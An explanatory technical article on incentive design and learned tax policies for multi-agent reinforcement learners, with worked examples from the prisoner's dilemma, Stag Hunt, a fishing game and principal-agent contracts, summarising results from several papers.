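# Learned tax policies and incentive designers for populations of reinforcement-learning agents

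## How incentives change what learning agents do

A learned tax policy is a set of tax rates that a computer program, called the planner, finds by trial and error in a simulated population. The members of the population, called agents, are also programs, and each adjusts its behavior to the tax to increase its own reward. The planner can use the same method to set subsidies, fines, tolls or side payments, and researchers call the general problem incentive design.

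The problem comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective outcome. Economists can derive the best rule only in fairly simple cases. They worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item more than forty years ago, but optimal designs for two or more items were still elusive when Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues reviewed the subject in *Deep mechanism design* (2025). A program can search for a rule without this derivation, but the rule it finds is not guaranteed to be the best one.

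### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86.

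Much of the work on learned incentives uses policy-gradient methods, in which the agent's policy is a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. After the agent plays some episodes, the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected return, so that actions which led to high rewards become more probable. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so an incentive affects it only through rewards it has collected. A bonus has no effect if the agent never tries the rewarded action, and if the agent tries it only occasionally, the effect builds up over many episodes.

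When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's reward depends on what all of them do. If one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the other player's best response, the behavior that earns it the most given what its opponent does, is always paper. Once the first player learns to play other moves, always playing paper is no longer the best response, even though the rules haven't changed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses this example to explain the moving target problem. It also points out that an agent whose reward has just gone up cannot easily tell whether its own new behavior or another agent's was responsible. Even if every agent overcomes these difficulties and maximizes its own reward, the group as a whole may do badly.

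### A dilemma, and a charge that removes it

The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows one agent's payoff, and its last row subtracts a charge of 3 for defecting.

| This agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
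|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Defect and pay a charge of 3 | 1 | −2 |

Without the charge, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Defecting also lowers the other agent's payoff by 3, from 3 to 0 if that agent cooperates and from 4 to 1 if it defects. So both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

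In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) attribute the incentive to defect to two motives, greed and fear. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator (4 − 3), and fear is the loss avoided by not being exploited (1 − 0), so each is worth 1 in this game. Simple gradient learners learned to defect in their experiments. Two agents that each began by cooperating a quarter of the time had a 0.004% chance of both cooperating after 4,000 episodes.

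Defecting lowers the other agent's payoff by 3. This is an externality, a loss or gain from an agent's action that falls on others rather than on the agent. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the agent for the externality. A carbon tax is a familiar example. Here the Pigouvian tax would be 3, but any charge above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, because defecting gains the agent only 1.

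A Pigouvian charge of 3, equal to the harm defection does to the other agent, leaves a defecting agent 2 worse off than if it had cooperated. Defection also lowers the pair's total by 2 (from 6 to 4, or from 4 to 2), so the agent's loss matches the pair's. A charge of 1.1 would also deter defection, but to choose it the planner must know that the agent gains 1 from defecting. To set the Pigouvian charge, the planner needs to know only the harm, because the agent can weigh its own gain. Suppose another action gained the agent 5 and harmed its neighbor by 3. Under a charge of 3 the agent would still take the action, and the two together would be better off by 2. A planner intent on preventing the harm would set a charge above 5 and lose that net gain.

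Papers on learning agents do not all measure the externality in the same way. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap between an agent's own marginal cost and society's. In the example, defecting lowers the pair's total payoff by 2 and raises the defector's by 1, so the gap is 2 − (−1) = 3, the textbook figure. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines externality in words much as economists do, but its formula is the fall in total welfare when one agent departs from the jointly best action. That gives 6 − 4 = 2, because it subtracts the defector's gain from the other agent's loss. A fine set by this formula is large enough to deter defection in this game, but not in one where defecting gained the defector 3 and lost the other agent 4. The total would fall by only 1, so a defector fined that amount would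 still come out 2 ahead.

A bonus of more than 1 for cooperating changes an agent's choice just as a fine for defecting does. Once both agents cooperate, nobody pays the fine, but the designer must pay both of them the bonus every round.

### The planner's problem

The general problem has the same shape. Write η for the numbers that the planner can adjust, which may be a single charge, a list of tax rates or the weights of a neural network. Write θᵢ for the parameters of agent i's policy, and Jᵢ for that agent's expected return after incentives: its ordinary rewards, plus what the planner pays it, minus what the planner charges it. W is social welfare, the one number into which the planner combines all the agents' outcomes, and C is the cost of the incentives. In a form close to that of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement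 Learning*, the planner has to

> choose η to maximize W(θ*) − C(η),
>
> where, for every agent i, θᵢ* maximizes Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ*; η).

Here θ* stands for all the agents' policies together, and θ₋ᵢ* for those of everyone except i. The second line is the best-response constraint. The planner can influence behavior only by choosing η, so this is a two-level problem, with the agents' optimizations inside the planner's.

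In the prisoner's dilemma, η is a single number, the charge. If welfare W is the sum of the ordinary payoffs, it is 2 for every charge below 1 and 6 for every charge above 1. A planner that raises the charge from 0.3 to 0.4 and waits for the agents to settle therefore sees no change in welfare, and can't tell whether it is moving in the right direction. Yang and colleagues use thresholds of this kind to explain why some planners fail in small test games but do tolerably well in a much larger simulated economy, where agents earn something at any tax rate and the planner always has a signal to learn from.

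At a charge of exactly 1, both actions give the same payoff, so welfare depends on how the agents break the tie. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) distinguish an optimistic planner, who assumes that agents pick whichever of their best responses suits the planner, from a pessimistic one, who prepares for the worst of them. They adopt the optimistic convention, which is generous to the planner when the agents are self-interested, although in a case this simple a charge of 1.01 removes the tie.

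The formula leaves W open, and the choice matters because more cooperation does not always mean more welfare. In the example, mutual cooperation adds 4 to the pair's total, so an institution that had to use up more than 4 in administration and enforcement to get it would do better to leave the agents alone. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) reports that the incentives that maximize cooperation, or minimize the institution's spending, generally do not maximize total payoff net of that spending.

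Baumann and colleagues note that a planner with no limit on its payments can always make every agent pursue the group's total reward by adding the rewards of all the others to each agent's own. These payments become very large as the population grows. Paying every agent the average reward costs less, but Yang and colleagues reject this because it weakens the incentive to work. In a group of a hundred, an agent that earns one more coin keeps a hundredth of it.

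The two-level problem is hard for a planner that has to learn a solution, for two reasons. First, each agent is already learning while the others change their behavior, and every change of tax also changes the reward that each agent is trying to increase. Second, the best tax rule changes as the agents adapt. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, if both sides learn at about the same speed, the planner's rule is always fitted to how the agents used to behave.

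Incentives also take time to change what agents do. Suppose two agents have learned to defect and the planner introduces a charge of 1.5. The agents still defect in that episode because their policies have not changed yet, and their ordinary payoffs still add up to about 2. If the planner subtracts the charges from its score, the score even falls from the previous episode. The benefit arrives only after the agents have had enough episodes to relearn, and by then the planner may have tried a dozen other charges. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the planner's role credits its actions with what happens in the same episode, so it connects the charge with the improvement only by luck.

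Calculus gives the same diagnosis. Apart from its cost, an incentive affects welfare only by way of the agents' policies, so its effect is a sum of products over the agents:

> dW/dη = Σᵢ (dθᵢ/dη) × (dW/dθᵢ).

The difficult factor is dθᵢ/dη, the change in what agent i learns when the incentive changes. A black-box planner, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, has no model of this factor and learns by trial and error. A meta-gradient planner computes it by differentiating through the agents' learning updates, which requires access to their parameters or a good approximation of them. A cruder approach is to update the planner slowly, so that the agents adapt quickly in an inner loop to incentives that change only gradually in an outer loop. Most convergence proofs assume some separation of speeds like this.

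### Who sets the incentives, and for whom

So far the incentives have come from a central planner that taxes or subsidizes everyone, but agents can also create incentives for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates raises the other's payoff by 3 and lowers its own by only 1, so a payment of 2 from one to the other, conditional on cooperation, leaves both better off. Agents can learn to make such payments, and they can also learn to penalize each other. Tacchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which human players gave up some of their own money to punish defectors, and cooperation rose. But the punisher loses reward immediately, while any benefit comes later and, in a large group, goes mostly to others, so punishing can become a social dilemma itself. Payments partly share this weakness.

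A central planner must be able to alter every agent's reward, so in practice it has to be something like a government or a platform owner. Payments between agents don't require that power, but Yang and colleagues object that they work only if somebody has chosen to build agents that make them.

Researchers run these simulations to help govern artificial agents and to learn about people, firms or states, often pursuing both aims in the same paper. For the first aim, the simulated agents are early examples of the systems to be governed. Yang and colleagues expect a future in which many firms' learning systems meet in the same markets. They also endorse using artificial agents as stand-ins for real actors, because they think reward-seeking learners approximate real actors' bounded rationality, meaning their limited ability to work out what is best for them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022)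 use much the same kind of learner in *The AI Economist*, which trains a tax planner in a simulated economy, but they call the learners' behavior rational. The two descriptions cannot both be fully right, and a simulation alone cannot show which is more accurate. People use rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and can respond to a tax in ways that are unavailable to a simulated worker.

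If a planner gets a population of policy-gradient learners to cooperate, that is direct evidence about policy-gradient learners. It is evidence about taxpayers only if they would respond the same way, which has to be shown separately.

### Kinds of evidence

Tacchetti and colleagues described the field in 2025 as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. The limited evidence comes from five kinds of work.

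Maheshwari and colleagues prove that a planner's adjustments will end at the incentive that is best for everyone if the agents learn in certain ways and play certain classes of games. The later *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) and *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) prove related results. These proofs do not establish whether real agents meet the conditions.

In small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, experimenters can calculate the best outcome, so they can measure how close a method gets to it and see where the method fails. Simulated economies are too complex for that, so experimenters instead test whether a learned policy beats rival policies in the same simulator, under the same definition of welfare. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the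 ranking of policies depends on the welfare formula and on agents responding to taxes only through the actions that the simulation allows. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

Experiments with people test whether policies learned on simulated players also work with humans. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* tests whether groups of people playing for money prefer a redistribution rule designed by a reinforcement learner. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, a policy for sharing out a common resource, learned on simulated players, sustained the resource when new groups of people played. Both studies used short games with a few clear moves, so their results may not apply to how people respond to a tax code.

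The most recent evidence comes from populations of language-model agents. Such an agent can read a rule and react to it at once, with no change to its parameters, so these experiments test whether incentives steer the kind of system that companies now deploy. The results need careful interpretation because a language model's training text includes many examples of the prisoner's dilemma, and a model that cooperates under a fine may not be doing so because of the fine.

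## What theory proves about incentives for learning agents

A planner could calculate the right charge if it knew what every agent gains from every action. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) studies a planner that lacks this knowledge and estimates the agents' preferences while it sets incentives. The planner has a target behavior and knows that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of known functions of everyone's choices, but it doesn't know the weights. In each round it announces incentives, observes what the agents do, and adjusts its estimated weights to reduce the prediction error. It then chooses incentives that, if the new estimates are right, make the target behavior a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own behavior alone.

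Suppose two fishers share a fishing ground. Fisher i catches xᵢ and earns xᵢ(12 − x₁ − x₂), so each extra unit caught lowers both fishers' earnings per unit by 1. Without a charge, each fisher catches 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. A planner who knows only that earnings have the form xᵢ(a − b(x₁ + x₂)) can infer from these catches only that a = 12b. If the planner then charges 1 per unit, each catch falls to 3.67, and only a = 12 and b = 1 fit both observations.

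Ratliff and Fiez prove that when observations contain no noise, the planner's prediction errors shrink to zero. If the observations also keep varying enough to reveal every weight, a condition called persistent excitation, the estimates approach the true weights exponentially fast. Agents that follow an update rule of a known form then converge to the desired behavior. For agents that play an equilibrium in every round, they prove only that some equilibrium lies near the desired one once the estimates are close, and the agents may be playing a different one.

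Persistent excitation is also awkward for a planner that wants to settle on one incentive, because a constant incentive soon stops producing new evidence. The paper's definition requires enough variation within every round, whereas control theorists usually require it over a window of several rounds. If each agent's choice is one number, a single round can provide enough variation only when one weight is unknown. The fishing planner above needed two rounds.

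### Charging for the current externality

A planner needs much less information if it can measure the harm that each agent is doing at the moment. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, the planner charges agent i an amount pᵢ per unit of its action, and after each round it moves the charge part of the way toward the agent's current externality:

> new pᵢ = (1 − β) pᵢ + β eᵢ(x).

Here β is a step size between 0 and 1, and eᵢ(x) is society's marginal cost minus the agent's own, given everyone's current actions. For the first fisher, eᵢ(x) is x₂, because each additional unit it catches reduces the second fisher's earnings by 1 on each of the second's x₂ units.

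The table starts with a charge of zero and uses β = ½. Both fishers face the same charge p, and each settles at a catch of 4 − p/3 before the planner updates the charge.

| Round | Charge per unit | Catch of each fisher (equal to the externality) | Earnings of each before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 17.78 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 17.98 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 3.04 | 18.00 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 18 |

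Each round, the gap between the charge and 3 shrinks to a third of its previous size. A catch of 3 each also maximizes the fishers' combined earnings, which are largest when the total catch is 6.

The general reason is that when the charge stops changing, pᵢ equals eᵢ, so each agent's own marginal cost plus its charge equals the marginal cost to society. In equilibrium, no agent can lower its own cost, including the charge, by making a small change, so no such change lowers the social cost either. If the social cost is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the agents must be at that point. The theorem also assumes that every charge leads to exactly one equilibrium, which shifts continuously as the charge changes.

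The fishing example lacks strict convexity and shows why that condition matters. Combined earnings depend only on the total catch, so catches of 4 and 2 earn as much together as 3 and 3. If the planner starts by charging one fisher 0 and the other 2, the same rule ends at charges of 2 and 4, and the first fisher catches 4 while the second catches 2. The total is still optimal, but the initial difference in charges persists, so the fisher who started with the lower charge gets the larger share.

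At the common charge of 3, each fisher pays 9 in tax and keeps 9, which is less than the 16 it earned before. The planner can fix this by giving each fisher's payment to the other. Each then has 18, and neither has a new reason to fish more, because its refund does not depend on its own catch. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which adaptive incentives with a balanced budget lead agents to the welfare optimum.

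Many earlier methods adjust the charge in whatever direction raises welfare. They can get stuck where a small change in the charge has no effect on behavior, as in the prisoner's dilemma below a charge of 1. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* has a traffic example with two roads in which nearly all the resting points of such a method are inefficient. The externality rule does not depend on a visible improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always costs the other agent 3, so with β = ½ the charge goes from 0 to 1.5 in one round and already deters defection. (The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the equilibrium jumps at a charge of 1.)

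Whether the charge comes to rest at all is a separate matter, and the proof of convergence needs three further conditions:

- The agents must settle at the equilibrium for every fixed charge. The paper assumes this and relies on other work that proves it for particular learning rules and games.
- The planner's steps must become negligible compared with the agents'. Both must also shrink, but slowly enough for learning to continue. Agents' steps of k^−0.6 in round k and planner's steps of k^−0.9 would do.
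- The charge must return to its resting point after a disturbance when the agents respond fully, and charges and actions must stay bounded.

For road tolls, the paper proves only local convergence, which means that the tolls have to start close enough to the right ones.

### Finding the smallest payment that works

Instead of assuming that agents settle, the next results make a weaker assumption about how much agents lose while learning. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have earned from the best single policy, with the payments as they actually were, minus what it did earn. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

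In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) considers one planner and one agent, whose actions affect both the planner's reward and the future state of their environment. The planner can offer payments but cannot give orders or impose fines. Helou assumes that the agent's regret is sublinear whatever the planner pays, and that the agent visits every state often enough for the planner to test it there.

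In the first phase, the planner uses binary search to look for the smallest payment that secures each action in each state. Suppose the agent would lose 0.4 by taking a certain action. The planner offers 0.5 for a batch of episodes, and the agent nearly always takes the action. The agent nearly always declines at 0.25 and again at 0.375, then accepts at 0.4375. Ten batches narrow the range of possible values from a width of 1 to about 0.001. Each batch must be long enough that an agent that kept choosing badly would break its regret bound. Otherwise, a refusal would not show that the offer was too low.

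In the second phase, the planner can pay the agent to take any action at a known price, and it uses reinforcement learning to find out which actions are worth paying for. The price just covers the agent's loss, so the planner bears that loss. The policy that earns the planner the most after payments therefore also maximizes the combined reward of the planner and the agent.

Welfare regret is the best possible total reward over T rounds minus the total that the planner and agent obtain. Helou bounds it, up to logarithmic factors, by the sum of three terms, which come from the test batches, the planner's learning and the agent's mistakes. Each term grows as T raised to a power below 1, so average welfare approaches the optimum as T increases. The paper's simulation uses a simpler incentive, a flat subsidy for an action that reduces pollution, and this raised welfare for one basic learner. The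 theorem has not been tested, and it covers a single agent rather than a population.

### Steering a group with payments that fade

A group of agents can settle in a bad equilibrium even when a better one exists. In the Stag Hunt, the usual example, two agents each choose to hunt or gather. In one equilibrium both hunt and get 5 each, and in another both gather and get 2 each. The table shows one agent's payoffs. Its last row adds payments from a planner, where α is a small bonus.

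| This agent's choice | Other agent hunts | Other agent gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | 4 | 2 |
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt and receive payments | 5 + α | 5 + α |

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that such payments work on any agents with sublinear regret. The planner pays an agent the bonus α for hunting, plus compensation of 5, the full range of the payoffs, if the other agent gathers. This makes hunting the better choice whatever the other agent does. Once both have learned to hunt, the planner still pays the bonus but almost never the compensation.

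The bonus has to be large enough that an agent loses reward when it makes a mistake, but a larger bonus also means the planner pays more. If the agents' regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best compromise is a bonus proportional to T^(−1/4). The average payment and the distance from the target behavior both shrink at that rate, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

Total spending still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. In their counterexample, two agents play the worse of two equilibria except in rounds when the payments on offer would break it. In those rounds they collect more than ½ between them, so a planner with a total budget of B can pay them at most 2B times. After that, the agents play the worse equilibrium forever, and their regret never exceeds the permitted amount.

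The payments can fade only because the target is already an equilibrium, and the fishers' joint optimum isn't one. If both catch 3, either could switch to 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18, so to sustain the optimum, a planner that can only pay would have to give each fisher at least 2.25 in every round. A fine would avoid this running cost. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether an ordinary player, who can't change the others' payoffs, could steer them through its own moves alone.

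Games with several moves are harder to steer, because the planner often sees only what the agents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough to steer agents in every game. If the cap can rise with the number of rounds T, the planner can steer them again, but the average payment and the distance from the target shrink only as T^(−1/8).

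They also left open whether a planner with this limited view could work out the best equilibrium while steering agents toward it. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, solve this problem for a planner that does not even know the agents' payoffs. The planner first tests the agents with payments to learn how much they prefer one action to another. Doubling the accuracy of these estimates takes about four times as many rounds. The planner then computes the best arrangement in which every agent gains by following its recommendations, and pays the agents to follow them. After T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8). The planner labels each round with a context, and the result assumes that every agent learns separately for each label, carrying nothing over from one to another.

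Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, object that sublinear regret typically requires careful use of the whole history, while people rely heavily on recent experience. They study Markovian agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards, as in several popular policy-gradient methods. For one family of these methods, they prove that a planner with enough rounds and large enough payments can bring the agents as close as it likes to a target from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. If the planner does not know how the agents learn, it needs a list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one, and payments that make the candidates behave differently, so that it can identify the rule before steering.

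Their experiments show how much harm a wrong guess does. In a Stag Hunt of 500 rounds, the agents learned either slowly or quickly, and a run counted as a success if it ended within 0.01 of the target.

| Planner's strategy | Slow learners: success rate, cost | Fast learners: success rate, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Tuned to fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
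| Infers the speed from behavior | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

A planner that overestimates how fast the agents learn pays too little and usually fails, while one that underestimates it succeeds but overpays. The experiments also included "avaricious" agents, which learn more slowly when payments are high and so can collect them for longer. With ten agents, each belonging to one of three possible types, a planner that chose its test payments deliberately identified the types almost perfectly in 30 rounds, while one that chose them at random took more than 300.

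### Contracts

So far the planner has paid for actions, but often it can observe only outcomes. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal offers a contract that ties payments to outcomes. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) extend such contracts to tasks with many steps. In a one-step version of their example, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it makes an effort, which costs it 0.8, and with probability 0.1 if it makes no effort. Success is worth 1.56 to the planner.

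The planner has to pay 1 for success to make effort worthwhile, since effort raises the chance of success by 0.8 and costs the agent 0.8. It then keeps 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing. If it offers 0.99, effort is no longer worthwhile, and the planner's average falls to 0.06. This drop is a serious problem because a learned contract is never exact. Ivanov and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how much the planner loses from estimation errors if it adds small extra payments, which they call nudging.

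Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy under the current contracts and finding the planner's best contracts against that policy. The first pass gets the last step of the task right, and each further pass extends the solution one step back, so a task of ten steps needs at most eleven passes. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both sides do the best they can from every point onward and the planner makes no threats it would later regret carrying out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) lets the planner commit to such threats in advance. The planner can then earn more by threatening to cut later payments if the agent leaves the intended path.

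Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a 7×7 grid. Each coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same color and 0.2 to the other. Selfish learners take each other's coins. The researchers trained the planner with full access to the agents' estimates of future reward, then trained new agents from scratch under the learned contracts. These agents came close to the highest possible total reward, and the planner paid out just above 30% of it. A simpler scheme with the same budget gave agents a constant share of total reward. It did much worse because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

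### The assumptions and deep learners

The externality is easy to measure in the fishing example because it is the other fisher's catch. In a game with many steps, it includes all of an action's effects on other agents' later rewards. The planner has to estimate these effects from simulations or from the agents' own estimates of future reward, which a government or platform could rarely inspect. Helou's search avoids this problem but needs a separate series of tests for every action in every state. On the Coin Game's grid, the two agents can occupy 2,401 combinations of squares, not counting the coins.

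Separate time scales are a problem with deep learners, which need many episodes to respond and are not guaranteed to settle. Separation is sufficient but not always necessary. If the fishers and the charge all move halfway to their targets at the same time, the charge overshoots to 3.33 but still ends at 3. Meta-gradient planners, covered in the next section, are designed to shorten the wait for learners to respond.

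Sublinear regret is no safer to assume, since Huang and colleagues note that the theorems that rely on it don't cover popular policy-gradient methods. Yorulmaz and Başar also require separate memories, but a neural network normally uses the same parameters in every context. There is some evidence that steering can work without these guarantees. Huang and colleagues trained a planner on a grid-world Stag Hunt played by two neural networks with thousands of parameters each. The planner saw only the agents' recent behavior but still moved them from catching hares to hunting the stag.

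All these results except those on contracts also assume that agents respond to the incentives without considering how their behavior will affect the planner's next incentives. Even the definition of regret takes past payments as given, so an agent that refuses a fair offer to get a better one later has high regret but may still earn more. A fisher that held its catch at 4 while the charges adjusted would earn 16 after tax instead of 9. A later section discusses this kind of manipulation.

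The Stag Hunt has more than one equilibrium, so the assumption of a single equilibrium fails there. When there are several equilibria, a planner can be optimistic or pessimistic about which one the agents will play. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that arbitrarily small bonuses often remove the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic results. In the Stag Hunt, a small bonus for hunting is not enough, because an agent that hunts alone loses 2, so the planner must also promise to compensate that loss. Ivanov and colleagues similarly handle multiple equilibria by requiring contracts that make the recommended action best whatever the other agents do. In the Coin Game, the new agents followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states on the large grid, but on a smaller grid the method performed well only with a form of nudging.

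## Small-game experiments with one central planner

A planner that knows how the agents learn can work out how a change in the incentive would alter their next learning step, and how that step would alter welfare. It therefore does not have to wait for the agents to settle before each adjustment. Most tests of this idea use small games whose best outcome is known.

### Looking ahead one learning step

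Baumann and colleagues built such a planner for two-player games like the prisoner's dilemma. After each round it observes both agents' moves and adds a reward or a punishment to each one's payoff. As before, θᵢ stands for the parameters of agent i's policy, η for the planner's parameters and W for welfare, here the sum of the ordinary payoffs. Write Rᵢ for agent i's expected ordinary payoff and Pᵢ for its expected payment from the planner, which is negative if the planner charges it. An agent with learning rate λ then changes its parameters by

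> Δθᵢ = λ × d(Rᵢ + Pᵢ)/dθᵢ.

The planner wants welfare to be high after this step. For a small step,

> W(θ + Δθ) ≈ W(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ × dW/dθᵢ.

On the right-hand side, η matters only through the payment Pᵢ, because the planner can change neither the agents' current policies nor their ordinary payoffs. A small change in η therefore changes welfare after the next step at the rate

> Σᵢ λ × (d²Pᵢ/dη dθᵢ) × dW/dθᵢ.

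For each agent, the term in brackets measures how much the incentive changes the agent's next step, and the last factor measures how much that step helps the group. The planner changes η a little in the direction that raises welfare, the agents take their step, and the cycle repeats.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, and suppose an agent cooperates with probability p = 0.5 and has a learning rate of 1. Its single parameter θ determines p through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so a small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) = 0.25 times as much. The planner already pays the agent 1 for cooperating. That exactly cancels the gain from defecting, so the agent's policy stays where it is. If the planner now offers one more unit:

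1. The expected payment rises by 0.5, because the agent cooperates half the time.
2. The slope of the expected payment with respect to θ rises by 0.25, so the agent's next step raises θ by 0.25.
3. The probability of cooperation rises by about 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.
4. Cooperation adds 2 to the pair's total whatever the other agent does, so welfare rises by 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125.

The calculation also gives 0.125 at a payment of 0.3, where the agent is still learning to defect, because a higher payment slows that learning. A planner that waited for the agents' behavior to settle would not detect this effect, since they end up defecting at both 0.3 and 0.4.

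A planner that counts the payment in full compares a benefit of 0.125 with a cost of 0.5, and cuts the payment before it can work. This comparison understates the benefit, because the cost belongs to one episode while the agent's greater readiness to cooperate carries over into later ones. If the planner gives the cost a weight of 0.1, it compares 0.125 with 0.05 and raises the payment. In this example it would do so at any weight below 0.25, a limit that shrinks in proportion to the agents' learning rate. Baumann and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit would be 0.0025, and a cost weight of 0.0002.

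Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, where agents reward each other. The cost term pushed these rewards toward zero as soon as training began, and too large a weight on it would keep them there. They warn that without a cost term, agents may give large rewards that serve no purpose.

A black-box planner cannot solve the problem by lowering the weight. It evaluates the extra unit within the same episode, where welfare does not change and the expected payment changes by 0.5. A lower weight shrinks only the payment term. As Yang and colleagues point out, the planner credits the right payment only if it happens to repeat that payment in a later episode, after the agents' behavior has improved.

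### Cooperation in three matrix games

Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on two agents that each began by cooperating a quarter of the time. The planner could raise or lower each agent's payoff by at most 3 per round. In all three games, the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The games differ in the payoffs when only one agent defects. The percentages in the table are the probability that both agents cooperate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

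| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs when one defects: defector, cooperator | 4, 0 | 3.5, 2 | 2, 0 |
| No planner, 4,000 episodes | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner, 4,000 episodes | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner switched off, 4,000 more episodes | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner whose payments must balance | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates the agents' values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

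The planner brought welfare close to its maximum of 6 in every game. Without a planner, welfare was about 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken it was already 5.44, because one agent usually ended up cooperating and the other defecting, so there was less room for improvement.

Agents in the Stag Hunt kept cooperating without the planner because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game. It is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents went back to defecting, or in Chicken, where the 53.8% cooperation rate varied by about 29 percentage points between runs. The temptation to defect is only half as large in Chicken as in the prisoner's dilemma, so some agents had probably not finished relearning to defect.

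In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner also learned to maintain cooperation with little intervention. It first rewarded cooperation, which requires less intervention than punishing defection while cooperation is rare. Once the agents cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding them and punished defection instead. The planner had to stay in place, but because the agents rarely defected, the amount it handed out per round fell toward zero.

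### Balanced payments and estimated values

Under the balance requirement, the planner can only move reward from one agent to the other. This made little difference in Chicken but a large one in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in the Stag Hunt is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution cannot do. Redistribution can still make cooperation the better choice in all three games, whatever the other agent does, if the planner moves 1.1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator. The difficulty was in learning that rule. The Stag Hunt results varied by 45 percentage points, as expected if seven of the ten runs reached about 99% and three ended near zero.

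One-step lookahead may be part of the reason. In this Stag Hunt, the total payoff when one agent cooperates and the other defects is 0 + 2, the same as the 1 + 1 when both defect. More cooperation by one agent therefore raises the total only to the extent that the other already cooperates, so the planner's signal weakens as both learn to defect.

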